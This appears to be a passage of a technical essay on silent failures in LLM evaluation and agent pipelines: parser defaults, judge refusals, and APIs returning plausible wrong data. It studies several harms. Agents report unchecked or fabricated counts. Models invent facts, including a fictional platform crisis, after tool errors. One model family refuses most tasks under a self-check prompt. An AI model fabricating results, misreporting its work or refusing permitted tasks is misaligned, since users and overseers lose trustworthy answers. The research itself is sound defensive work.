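| Treatment of the 238 unreadable verdicts | Reported unsafe rate | Rate if failures were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 60 / 10,000 = 0.60% | 0.98% |
| Leave them out | 60 / 9,762 = 0.61% | 1.00% |
| Count them as unsafe | 298 / 10,000 = 2.98% | 3.36% |

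With evenly spread failures, leaving out the unreadable verdicts gives the true unsafe rate, and counting them as safe is nearly as accurate. With the uneven failures, both methods miss about two-fifths of the unsafe outputs. The parser's success rate is 97.6% in both cases, so the team can't use it to tell them apart.

Counting unreadable verdicts as unsafe gives an estimate three times the true rate in both situations, because most unreadable verdicts come from the far more numerous safe outputs. That default may be right for deciding whether to send an output to a customer, but it is a bad way to measure the rate.

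The team can report only that between 0.60% and 2.98% of outputs are unsafe, because 238 verdicts are unreadable. In general, if k of n verdicts are "unsafe" and u are unreadable, the rate lies between k/n and (k + u)/n. These worst-case bounds assume that the readable verdicts are right, but they assume nothing about why the others are missing.

The width of the range is u/n, the parser's failure rate, so measuring a rarer behaviour requires a more reliable parser. A failure rate of 2.4% is too high for measuring something that happens 1% of the time. It is far too high for something that happens once in 10,000 outputs, because the range would run from almost zero to about 2.4%.

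Keeping the count also helps the team find the outputs that need checking. If people read the 238 outputs and recognise the 40 unsafe ones, the estimate becomes 1%, and this takes about 2% of the work of reading everything. A default of "safe" would have mixed those 238 in with thousands of others.

### When the judge will not answer

Uneven failures of this kind are quite likely in safety testing, because a judge may refuse to handle dangerous material. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) had Claude score answers from several small Portuguese-language models on a scale of 1 to 10. Claude refused to score any answer to two of the six safety prompts. The provider returns a refusal as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", so the reporting code averaged the other four scores without noting the gap. The team found the same gap in all eight of the project's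 earlier reports.

Their own model averaged 9.00 on the four prompts that Claude scored. If each missing score could be anything from 1 to 10, its average over all six prompts lies between 6.33 and 9.33. For a rival that averaged 9.75, the range is 6.83 to 9.83. The ranges mostly overlap, so these scores don't show which model gave the better answers. Four prompts would have been too few anyway, as Menezes and colleagues point out.

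The same project used the opposite default in a larger test with 218 dangerous requests, where a keyword search looked for refusals and treated every other reply as a failure to refuse. It counted six failures (2.8%). When the team read those six replies, four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real failure (0.46%).

In *JudgeSense*, one judge declined a quarter of the items in a test about the relevance of medical passages, while another declined none of them when given identical prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that such verdicts are "not missing at random", meaning roughly that the gaps may depend on the missing values. They publish worst-case bounds beside their estimates. They also count refusals separately from unreadable replies, because a program that mixes the two will report refusals as formatting problems.

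### Evaluations that parsers distorted

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) documented a parser bug in their evaluation. They asked two small models trivia questions, objected to the answers and recorded whether the models gave in. A judge model then labelled each answer. In the first graded run, 190 answers were labelled correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect, with an initial accuracy of 100%.

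The parser recorded every "INCORRECT" verdict as "CORRECT" because it searched for "CORRECT" first, and "INCORRECT" contains that word. The bug was easy to notice because it left no answers marked incorrect, and the researchers had read transcripts in which the model settled on a wrong answer. They changed the parser to match whole words and to test for "INCORRECT" first. A bug that converted only a third of the wrong answers would have produced a believable accuracy.

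A subtler error in the same study gave believable numbers. Trivia graders commonly mark a reply right if it contains the expected answer. A model that gives in might say, "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", which contains "Mars" and so counts as having held firm. Models that give in often mention the answer they are abandoning, so this grader failed on the behaviour the study was measuring. When Aamir and Bin Adil switched to the judge, the measured rate of giving in rose by about 18 percentage points for one model and 24 for the other. They only partly checked the judge by hand, so these increases are approximate.

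Parsers can also distort comparisons between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, a parser based on fixed text patterns failed to find an answer in 1.1% to 83.0% of replies, depending on the model. The failure rate was 4.9% for the smaller model in the Apertus family and 21.2% for the larger one. If a grader marks these failures as wrong answers, the larger model can score at most 78.8%, even if every answer the parser finds is correct.

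Newer models have the problem too. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) reports parsing issues at a rate of nearly 30% for Google's Gemma 4 26B, and overlong replies were the main cause of failure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7. The evaluation excluded such replies from its scores, but it kept the final answers that Qwen3.6-Plus was forced to give when its reasoning budget ran out. If models run out of space mostly on hard questions, which seems likely, the exclusions inflate the other models' scores.

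Unreadable replies can look like bias. One judge in *JudgeSense* seemed to prefer the first of two responses only 4.5% of the time, when an unbiased judge would do so about half the time. It appeared this way because 43% of its replies were malformed.

The largest distortion I would treat with caution comes from *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*.

 

Dwivedi and Soni had Llama 3.3 70B sort news articles into four topics. When the prompt included five worked examples, their first parser failed on 76% of the replies and gave the model an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.256. A second parser failed on 2% and gave 0.785. But the first parser, as they print it, searches for a topic name anywhere in the reply, so it would have found the topic in the reply they present as a failure. The topic in that reply also appears later than the study's 20-token limit would allow. Something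 other than the printed code probably explains much of the gap between the two parsers. Their advice to publish the parser's failure rate is still sound.

### Keeping the gap visible

The shop's program could have avoided losing the complaint by reading the stop reason before it parsed anything. A reply that stopped at the cap is incomplete even if it contains a usable label, since the model may have written "no complaint" halfway through its reasoning and then reversed that conclusion. The stop reason also identifies refusals, which need different handling.

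If the program still has no label, it should store a separate value such as "unknown". The staff can then review these messages, and a later program can't mistake them for judged ones. Wu's tools lacked such a value during a backup failure that lasted 60 days. The operating system was blocking both the backup and the diagnostic tools, and the tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. The tools now record "denied" separately from "empty".

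Retrying helps if failures are random. If 2% of replies are unreadable and each attempt is independent, three attempts leave eight unreadable replies in a million. But retrying won't help if a judge refuses a particular prompt every time, as Claude did with two prompts in the Portuguese test. A message that reached the cap once will probably reach it again unless the program raises the cap. So the program needs to limit retries and record "unknown" when they run out.

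It should also count every default, repair and retry, and show the counts beside the result. Menezes and colleagues changed their reports to give the number of scored items in each cell and the judge's refusals for each model. *ATLAS* (2025), a science benchmark, publishes each model's rate of extraction errors, most of which come from truncated replies and broken JSON. These counts are needed even when the overall success rate is high. *Context Over Content* (2026) reports 100% parse coverage for 18,240 safety verdicts, using a parser with four stages: a keyword search, a search for variant wordings, a threshold on a numerical score and a second language model. Full coverage means that every reply got a label, but how far to trust the labels depends partly on how many came from the later stages.

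Parser bugs do less harm when researchers adopt two easy habits, checking the totals for impossible values and keeping the raw replies. An impossible value might be a count of zero for a category that people have seen examples of. Aamir and Bin Adil had kept their raw replies, so after each fix they only had to repeat the grading, which took minutes. Producing the transcripts had taken hours of computing.

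When a value is missing, using a default is sometimes better than stopping. If the program marks the default, whoever uses the result can still choose whether to stop or continue.

### What a schema guarantees

Constrained decoding prevents many parsing problems by restricting the model to output that fits a schema, a formal description of the permitted form. A schema might require an object with a "label" field whose value is either "complaint" or "no complaint". A language model writes one token, or short piece of text, at a time. As *The Constraint Tax* (2026) explains, the software masks every token that would break the schema, so the model has to choose among the rest. A finished reply will always parse, but a reply that reaches its length limit can still break off in the middle.

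The schema guarantees that a tool call is valid, but not that it is correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this with tool calls from four families of models. Models from the Llama and Mistral families already wrote valid calls every time, and the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. Unless the schema also changed calls that were already valid, about ten calls in every hundred went from invalid to valid but wrong, so a program that would have rejected them now carries them out.

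A schema can also force a false answer. If the only permitted labels are "complaint" and "no complaint", the model has to pick one even for a blank message. Adding "cannot tell" lets the model abstain, though it may not do so when it should. *The Constraint Tax* warns that a rigid schema can also lead small models to give wrong answers in a valid form, because it leaves no room for intermediate steps they may need to write out.

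Teams therefore need to measure form and content separately, as *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) does. In its content check, a strict comparison counted "TechCorp Inc" as wrong because the expected answer was "TechCorp Inc.", with a full stop. Ignoring such differences removed ten apparent errors and left 13 real ones.

### Does AI-written code make this worse?

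Language models now write much of the code that surrounds them, including parsers and exception handlers. Parris argues that this code tends to hide its failures, and built a scanner with 15 checks, 13 of them automated, to look for such problems. The main comparison covers 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people, matched by programming language and size. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings per file and the human files 0.242, a ratio of 1.80. The ratio was 2.27 in Python, 1.86 in JavaScript and 1.42 in TypeScript.

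The scanner found the clearest difference in exception handling, with 263 failures in the AI files and 185 in the human files. The human files had more failures in unsupervised background tasks, with 96 compared to 80 in the AI files. The two groups were almost equal on scattered fallbacks and on results presented with too much confidence.

Parris's explanation is the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters will usually score a program that crashes below one that returns something, even if the output is wrong. Over many rounds of training, a model could learn to write code that swallows exceptions. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, and Parris leaves the direct test, comparing a model before and after that training, to future work. Models may also have copied broad handlers from the human code they learned from, or received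 more tasks that call for exception handling. And if raters do reward hidden failure, that should also produce more scattered fallbacks and overconfident results, but the study found no difference in either.

The comparison is moderate evidence that AI-written code swallows more exceptions. It is observational, the scanner's severity ratings are rules of thumb, and some of the patterns the scanner flags are harmless in context. The AI files came from 135 repositories and the human files from 279, so the AI sample contains more files from the same projects, and files from the same project probably share habits. The results also depend heavily on the sample. An earlier pilot with 300 files in each group found a ratio of only 1.32 overall and no real difference in Python, the language with the largest ratio in the later study. In TypeScript, one human-written file accounted for 22 of the 32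 serious findings in the human group.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* reports 170 silent failures, but they are less relevant here than that number suggests because all of them are security weaknesses. Automatic screening picked out 252 candidates, and the researchers rejected 82 after reading them. In one confirmed case, an agent had to repair code that let outsiders run commands on the machine. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, and the tests passed because they used only harmless input. The nearest the study comes to a silent default is just four cases in which the agent left an insecure default setting in place.

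The study also cannot show that AI code is worse than human code, because it has no human comparison. All seven of its agent frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date, and were tested only on Python code. The study does give a reason to doubt that a second agent will catch the first one's mistakes. Of the 170 failures, 107 came from 26 tasks on which at least three frameworks failed in similar ways, and reviewer agents rarely stopped a flaw.

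Agents often don't test exception handlers. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 sets of code changes submitted by agents and found that error-handling code was the part tests most consistently missed, with miss rates as high as 86.0% in Java and 81.0% in Python. This code normally runs only when something else has failed, so it may not be exercised until a live incident. Yet it can be among the quickest code to test. A test that gives the parser a reply cut off mid-string, like the one that emptied Loud Camel's scan, runs in milliseconds and doesn't call a model.

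## Tools that report success with wrong data

A parser can reject a reply that is cut off mid-string, but it will accept a complete reply that contains the wrong number. Agents get many numbers from APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program request data or actions from another. A web API answers each request with a status code, and 200 means success. In a silent API failure, the API returns status 200 with a plausible result that does not answer the request.

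### A filter that does nothing

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service that searches for people by job and employer. They searched for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. With the job and size range in the service's own format, "vp" and "51,200", the search returned 28,417 people. When they wrote the range as "51-200", it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter, because the service had discarded the filter it couldn't parse. When they wrote "vice_president" instead of "vp", it returned nobody. Every reply had status 200 and no error field.

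An agent that receives the number 160,884 has no reason to stop. If its task is to plan a mailing, it may correctly multiply that number by the price of a letter and recommend a budget almost six times too large.

A false zero can also do harm. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on tasks that led to this error, and 94 runs ended with an empty result. In 41% of those runs the model told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. The model retried with a different value in only 11 runs, and no retry worked. For instance, when asked for people in information security, models tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service files that department under "it".

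The models did much better when they could see the permitted values. One parameter's description gave only one of the 18 accepted terms as an example, and the models chose a wrong term in 88 of 88 attempts. When the researchers listed the terms in the schema, the failures fell to 0 of 89. Across 27 vendors, 44 of 61 faulty requests failed silently when the rule was stated only in prose, compared with 0 of 111 when a machine could check it. This contrast is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the requests passed through a gateway whose validator raised 110 of the 111 errors, and a validator can enforce only machine-readable rules. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with the company that runs the gateway.

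### Fifteen research services

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi tested 15 public APIs that researchers use to look up things like genes, chemicals and papers. They sent each API the same query without a filter, with the documented filter, and with two or three plausible but wrong names for the filter. Ten of the 15 ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with status 200, which means success. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct count. iNaturalist, which collects wildlife sightings, returned 18,185 instead of 11,212, an error that a person would probably be much less likely to notice.

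Three APIs also dropped a filter if its value contained a typo, such as a malformed date. Of the 14 APIs that the team could test with oversized requests, six returned fewer records than requested and gave no error. Counting all three kinds of mistake, 11 of the 15 APIs failed silently at least once.

The 11 in 15 figure is not the share of requests that go wrong, because the team chose mistakes likely to provoke a failure, and an agent has to make one of them first. On nine of these APIs, unguarded agents with correct documentation got 92.1% of their counts right.

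*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 15 scientific tools. The team confirmed 91 silent failures, of which 52 arose in the APIs and 25 in the wrappers, the code that connects an API to an agent. Few came from the agent itself. In a typical case, an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent presents them as the complete set. The team tested likely faults that a language model had found in the documentation, so the audit is better evidence of where such failures arise than of how often they occur.

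### Checking a count without knowing the answer

Dip and colleagues built a guard called SilentGuard, which runs in the harness and tests an API's answer by sending it further queries. For counts, it uses an invariant that holds whatever the true number is. Take all the records that meet condition A. Each of them either meets condition B or doesn't, and none can do both, so

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

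where N is the number of records that match.

Suppose a catalogue has 400 records. Of these, 100 are tumour samples (A), 200 passed a quality check (B), and 70 meet both conditions. The agent needs to find N(A and B), so the correct answer is 70.

| What the API does | N(A and B) | N(A and not B) | Sum | N(A) | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies both filters | 70 | 30 | 100 | 100 | Passes |
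| Ignores B | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | Fails |
| Reads "and" as "or" | 230 | 270 | 500 | 100 | Fails |
| Adds one to every count | 71 | 31 | 102 | 101 | Fails |
| Ignores A | 200 | 200 | 400 | 400 | Passes, though 200 is wrong |
| Matches B too loosely | 82 | 18 | 100 | 100 | Passes, though 82 is wrong |

If the API ignores B, both queries on the left return N(A), so their sum is 2 × N(A). This equals N(A) only if there are no tumour samples, in which case the answer of zero is still correct.

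If the API ignores A in all three queries, the numbers still agree. SilentGuard therefore repeats the test with A and B swapped. N(A and B) plus N(B and not A) should equal N(B), but the API returns 200 for each of the three, so the sum is 400 instead of 200. Testing a query with k conditions takes 2k extra queries, or six for three conditions.

Exchanging the conditions doesn't reveal the error in the last row, where the API treats 12 tumour samples marked "pass with warnings" as if they were marked "pass". It does so in every query, so its answers are consistent with one another. Dip and colleagues also built an API that inflated its counts and adjusted its other answers to satisfy the identity. The check caught at most 2.8% of those false counts, and only a second source of data could expose the rest.

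The check can also reject a correct count. If ten tumour samples have no entry for quality, an API may leave them out of both queries on the left. The sum is then 70 + 20 = 90, so the check fails even though 70 is correct. Totals that change between queries can cause the same problem. The identity held in all 25 queries that the team tried on live APIs, but 25 is a small sample.

### Warnings against enforcement

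Asking the agent to be careful has not worked well, though it would be simpler. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into the tools of six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure probably overstates how many faults they noticed, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault. Telling them in the prompt to check each result made no difference.

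Dip and colleagues tested several remedies on the same tasks. In each of their 36 main tasks, an agent must find how many of 400 invented records meet two or three conditions. The agent queries a service that returns only a count, so it can't inspect the records. The researchers made the service fail in six ways, four of which appear in the table above. In the fifth, the service never reported more than five matches, and in the sixth, it ignored the word "not". Each fault occurred on every call. Each of seven open models did every task twice under each fault and twice with no fault.

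Without a guard, the models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a fault. The rate was 72.3% with a checklist in the prompt, 73.8% when the agent's own model reviewed each call before it ran, and 72.2% with warnings based on learned rules. The warnings used the method from *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which learns from normal replies what a reply should look like. In that paper's tests on faults from real incidents, the method caught 25 of 30 violations in structured values but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text. Such rules seldom detect a wrong count because it looks like any other count.

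Next, the team used a judge model to separate the effect of evidence from the effect of enforcement. They varied whether the judge saw the results of the extra queries, and whether its verdict was advice to the agent or an order that the harness enforced.

| Wrong answers under faults | Verdict as advice | Verdict enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the extra queries | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge with the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

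Neither evidence nor enforcement achieved much alone. With the evidence, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulted runs, but agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those flagged runs. The agents had noticed at least some of the warnings. After warnings from an early version of the check, their average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

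The agents may have answered because the task seemed to require a number, so the researchers added a short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined". They also tried a harness that left failed counts visible but accepted only counts that had passed the check. SilentGuard also repeats a call that fails the check. If the new result fails too, it removes the number from the reply and adds an explanation for the agent. If the agent still reports an unchecked count, SilentGuard rejects the answer up to twice and then reports that the count cannot be determined.

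The next table compares these methods, and includes three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that the team tested later.

| Wrong answers under faults | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Only checked counts accepted, failed count visible | 8.8% | 31.5% | 34.0% | 36.1% |
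| SilentGuard withholds the count | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Permission to abstain made a large difference to the open models only when combined with evidence. A prompt that gave the same permission and a general caution, without any check, left 73.3% wrong. With the warning and permission, the open models ranged from 0% to 59% wrong depending on the model, but with SilentGuard none exceeded 4%. Comparing these two conditions is the fairest test of enforcement, because SilentGuard's message also tells the agent that it may abstain.

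Hiding a number that fails the check also matters. When agents could still see the number, they often kept sending new queries until one passed, then reported that query's count even though it answered a different question. This accounted for 130 of the open models' 266 wrong answers under that method.

When the prompt explained the check, the three GPT-5.6 models could run it themselves, and only 4.5% of their answers under faults were wrong. But their accuracy without faults fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused most tasks. With SilentGuard, accuracy without faults was 98.1%. The team wrote no predictions before these later runs, and Genentech, the biotechnology company that all three researchers list as an affiliation, doesn't allow the team to release the logs. Of the 39 predictions the team wrote before the planned experiments, 26 held.

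### The price of withholding

SilentGuard rarely finds the right number when the API is broken. Under faults, adding the guard cut the open models' correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, and in 95.8% of runs the user got no count. Most of the lost correct answers probably come from the fault that makes the API ignore "not". The original queries don't use that word, so their counts are right, but the guard's own check queries use it and fail. Without faults, accuracy was 84.9% with or without the guard.

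Dip and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of tasks meet a fault, SilentGuard would answer 67% of all tasks, with 3.3% of those answers wrong. An unguarded agent would answer 90%, with 24.6% wrong. Over 1,000 tasks, SilentGuard would therefore give about 35 fewer right answers and about 200 fewer wrong ones. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

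The 1.7% figure applies only to six fault types that the team knew about when it designed the check. After fixing the design, the team wrote six more types and ran 216 counting tasks through the harness without a model. SilentGuard reduced wrong counts from 132 to 53, but it also reduced correct counts from 84 to 41. All 53 remaining wrong counts came from faults that left the identity intact. The resulting error rate of 24.5% across all 216 tasks is a better guide to unfamiliar faults than 1.7%, though the team invented these faults too.

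An alternative version tried to repair failed counts by calculating them another way. On the six new fault types, it returned 79 correct counts, nearly twice as many as SilentGuard, but also 102 wrong ones, 49 of which it had marked as verified.

Repeating every call takes fewer resources than any of these methods, and it works better when the fault is brief. On ToolMaze, a benchmark by other researchers, agents completed 60.4% of tasks with blind retries and 47.6% with SilentGuard when only the first call to a tool failed. Retrying helped little when faults recurred. It also repeated bookings, payments and messages an average of 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. Most of ToolMaze's tools allow no exact test such as the count identity, so SilentGuard could only warn the agent when it used those tools.

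### What happened on live services

For a more realistic test, Dip and colleagues gave agents access to nine of the public APIs with documentation that contained one wrong filter name. Without a guard, the seven open models gave wrong counts in 89.8% of runs. With SilentGuard, they did so in 21.3% of runs, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%.

A much simpler check produced nearly all of the improvement. Before sending a request, SilentGuard compares its parameters with the API's published list and rejects any that aren't on it. This check alone left 21.0% wrong. It also let agents recover, because the rejection usually listed the valid names.

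The results were worse for APIs that put filters inside a single search string, where a list of parameters doesn't help. SilentGuard left 57% of answers wrong for NCBI's gene database and 51% for Europe PMC, a collection of biomedical papers, but none for ChEMBL. The team replayed 60 wrong answers from APIs of this kind and found that the count identity would have caught eight. In 38 cases, the agent had requested the wrong thing, for example by using a plain word in place of a field. The API answered these queries consistently, so no test of the API could reveal the mistake.

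In another test, the documentation gave a valid date parameter for iNaturalist but the wrong date format, and the API ignored dates in that format. Checking only against the parameter list did not catch the error, and every answer was wrong. SilentGuard also changes a filter's value to see whether the count changes. With this added check, 20.0% of responses were wrong, only 2.9% were correct, and the rest were abstentions.

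The main result therefore comes from a favourable setting, in which the guard's designers also chose the faults. The comparison between warning and withholding is more reliable, because both used the same check on the same tasks and the gap appeared in models from several developers. For a team that builds its own harness, the parameter check is probably the first thing to add, because it has almost no overhead and helped most on the live services. The count identity takes more queries, but it can catch some failures that a list of names cannot.

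### How an error message became a platform crisis

So far the wrong data has looked like data. A model can also receive an error message where it expects data, and write it up as a finding. The invented "Hugging Face platform crisis" in Wu's personal-assistant system began in this way. Each night a job read about 290 notes, had a model extract points of interest from them, and had a model combine these points into a digest. One night it went wrong as follows:

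1. Text copied from the web contained a stray surrogate, a code that is meaningful only as half of a pair.
2. The function that writes JSON failed when it reached this code, so the request to the model broke off partway.
3. The adapter, the program that forwards requests to model providers, rejected the broken request with status 400, which means "bad request".
4. A logging function printed the error on standard output, the channel a program uses for its results. Diagnostic messages belong on a separate channel, standard error.
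5. The script that had called this function saved everything on standard output as the points extracted from the notes. Its store filled up with lines that read "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
6. The second model call received these lines with an instruction to find connections across fields. The model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face.
7. The delivery program sent the analysis to the user as an ordinary digest.

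By the third step, a program had detected the problem and returned a clear error code, but the fourth step turned that error into data. Wu later added several protections, such as cleaning up stray surrogates and instructing the model not to invent facts. The most important was a three-character change, ">&2", which sends the logging function's messages to standard error. With it, the model would have received no error text to write about.

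Wu suggests that the model wrote about platform trouble because this was the most likely story to fit a set of error codes. That is plausible, but Wu didn't test it. One way to do so would be to give other models the same input.

Two other incidents in Wu's system had a similar structure. In one, the program saved an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told them to change a security setting on their computer. In the other, the model received a list of recent papers relevant to the user's project and announced a software release that had never happened. The papers were real, but nothing in the prompt explained why they were there.

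### Is "fail-plausible" behaviour new?

Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible", meaning that a system turns an internal error into output that is coherent and fits the context but is false. Wu considers it specific to systems built on language models. He argues that it is a property of the system rather than the model, because in all four incidents of this type the model did what its training had prepared it to do.

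One of the four incidents counts against both claims. A weekly review job failed to get a reply from its model and switched to a fallback that filtered lines of text mechanically. The fallback sent leftover headings to the user as if they were the review, and recorded that a model had written it. The output looked plausible enough to go unnoticed for weeks. Wu comments that "Fabrication does not require a model", which is hard to reconcile with a category that only language models can produce. Ordinary code also produced Loud Camel's plausible but false report that no item was relevant.

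The underlying problem isn't new to research on language models either. *Tools Fail* (2024) examined whether models notice wrong tool outputs that come without an error signal, and described their tendency to trust these outputs too much. The amount the model added in the Hugging Face case does seem new. A default puts only one wrong value in a field, whereas the model supplied a subject, a cause and an argument, which make a false report more convincing. But Wu's evidence for treating this as a separate class is thin. It consists of four incidents from one system, which Wu classified with the help of an AI model that also worked on the system.

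It is easier to test whether the system or the model is responsible. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) required a model to call a tool that always returned something unusable. A second model judged whether the reply was honest about this. A reply counted as dishonest, regardless of intent, if it presented a value the tool hadn't supplied, passed on garbled content as the answer, or gave a false reason for refusing. The main experiment used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 688 requests.

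Under the standard prompt, 45.3% of replies were dishonest when the tool returned the status "ok" with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, compared with none when the status was "error". The model was the same in both cases, so the difference strongly supports Wu's emphasis on the system. The Hugging Face case resembles the "ok" condition because the error text arrived in the place reserved for valid notes.

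But the model and its instructions also matter. Under the standard prompt, 14.10% of all replies were dishonest. When Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin by writing either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", the rate fell to 0.87% with the same faulty tools. Smaller models had higher rates. In the counting experiment, too, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer after 11.3% of faults and GPT-5.6 Luna after 63.2%, although both received the same warning from the same harness.

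Wu's claim is therefore half right. The surrounding software determines whether an error reaches the model looking like data, but the model and the prompt affect how the model responds. Fixing the software first still makes sense because moving log messages to the right channel works with any model, while a prompt that one model follows may have little effect on another.

Naming a failure state helped in Sethi's test because a redacted or garbled value is visibly unusable, so a model with permission to report failure can recognise when to do so. When a tool ignores a filter, the result shows no sign of the fault, which is why permission alone helped so little in the counting tasks.

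### Three-quarters of failures in multi-agent systems

*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. Its results give a rough idea of how many failures are silent. The researchers found that 75.17% of failures were silent, meaning that the system finished normally and returned a plausible but unusable answer. These answers were either vague or incomplete (about 48% of all failures) or named a wrong fact or entity (about 28%). Empty answers made up 16% of failures, and most of the rest were crashes and timeouts.

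The figure is a share of failures, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of the systems' answers were wrong. MAESTRO includes 12 systems, each run at least 20 times, but the failure analysis comes from a part of the study that compares only three general designs on question-answering tasks. These ran on small models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

In a test of this kind, almost any wrong answer to a question counts as silent. A high share of silent failures is therefore expected from systems that seldom crash, and it is weak evidence of how many failures began with a faulty tool. The finer categories are also uncertain because GPT-4o-mini assigned them. When Ma and colleagues gave the final answers to three other models, the models often agreed on whether an answer was wrong but disagreed about the type of failure. For example, one system replied that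 its tools couldn't determine which country a politician came from. One judge called this an empty answer and another called it a wrong fact, so the same honest refusal could count as a loud failure or a silent one.

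## Graceful degradation that hides faults

A pipeline can also hide a fault by working around it. If the shop's model provider goes down, the sorting program can try again, send the message to another provider or search it for words such as "refund", and the staff still get a label. Engineers call this graceful degradation, which means continuing at lower quality or with fewer functions when a part fails. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends it in *Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*. Under that guidance, a component may keep working with slightly stale data, alternate data or no data when something it depends on fails.

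The common forms of graceful degradation differ in what people can notice. The last column assumes that the program records only whether each request succeeded.

| Form | What the user can see | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | A longer wait | A success, and a slightly higher bill |
| Another provider | Perhaps a change of style | A success, and charges from the second provider |
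| Smaller model | Weaker answers to hard requests | A success, often faster and cheaper than usual |
| Cached answer | An answer that may be out of date | A success, and fewer calls to the model |
| Rule-based answer | Stiff wording, or just a plausible label | A success, and fewer calls to the model |
| Skipped check | Nothing | Nothing, except perhaps fewer rejected items |

A retry that works usually does little harm, since the answer comes from the same model. A switch to a smaller model is hard to notice because the answers look much the same, and the operator's figures for speed and cost may even improve. When a program skips a check, the answers stay the same but the protection is gone, as in the eight scripts in Wu's system whose guard failed open. Silent defaults in parsers are the simplest kind of rule-based answer.

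### What the availability figure leaves out

Suppose the main route answers 95% of its requests correctly and the backup answers 80% of its requests correctly. If the main route handles a share m of all requests, the overall share of correct answers is 0.95m + 0.80(1 − m). This is about 94.9% when m is 99%, but 90.5% if the main route starts timing out and m falls to 70%. The share of wrong answers nearly doubles, from 5.15% to 9.5%, while availability stays at 100% because every request still gets an answer.

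By the formula for comparing two failure rates, a team would have to grade about 560 answers from before the change and 560 from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing the loss. Counting switches to the backup is far easier, because the backup's share of requests has gone from 1% to 30%, and a few dozen requests from each period would reveal that without any grading. The true loss could also be larger than calculated if the main route times out mostly on long, difficult requests, since the backup will probably score below its usual 80% on those.

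Hiding a fault also removes the safety margin that a backup provides. If two independent routes are each down 1% of the time, both are down together 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of the time, which is about 53 minutes a year. If the first route fails and nobody notices, the service is down whenever the second route is, which is 1% of the time, or more than three and a half days a year. Nothing looks wrong until the second route's next outage, which may be weeks away. The 53-minute estimate is also too low if the routes share an account or a piece of software. If that shared part is down 0.1% of the time, the service is down at least 0.1% of the time, however many routes it has.

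### An autopilot that coped too well

Aviation had this problem decades before language models did. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argued that a series of accidents and near-accidents happened because automation handled faults without giving the crew enough feedback, not because of automation itself. In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power, and the autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it could correct no further. By then the crew had no time to find the cause. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, badly damaged.

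In another of Norman's cases, an autopilot compensated as a plane lost fuel from one wing. The flight engineer mentioned a puzzling fuel reading, the captain then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right, and the crew found the leak when the plane was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. An autopilot moves the same controls that the pilots use, so the problem had been visible in the wheel's position. As with the unread log line in Wu's system, nothing had drawn anyone's attention to it.

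Norman suggests that if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot, the first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". A pipeline can provide a similar warning through a regular report of how often the program retries or switches routes, and whether that number is rising. Models can also compensate for faults. In 2025, Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes helped hide serving faults from Anthropic's evaluations.

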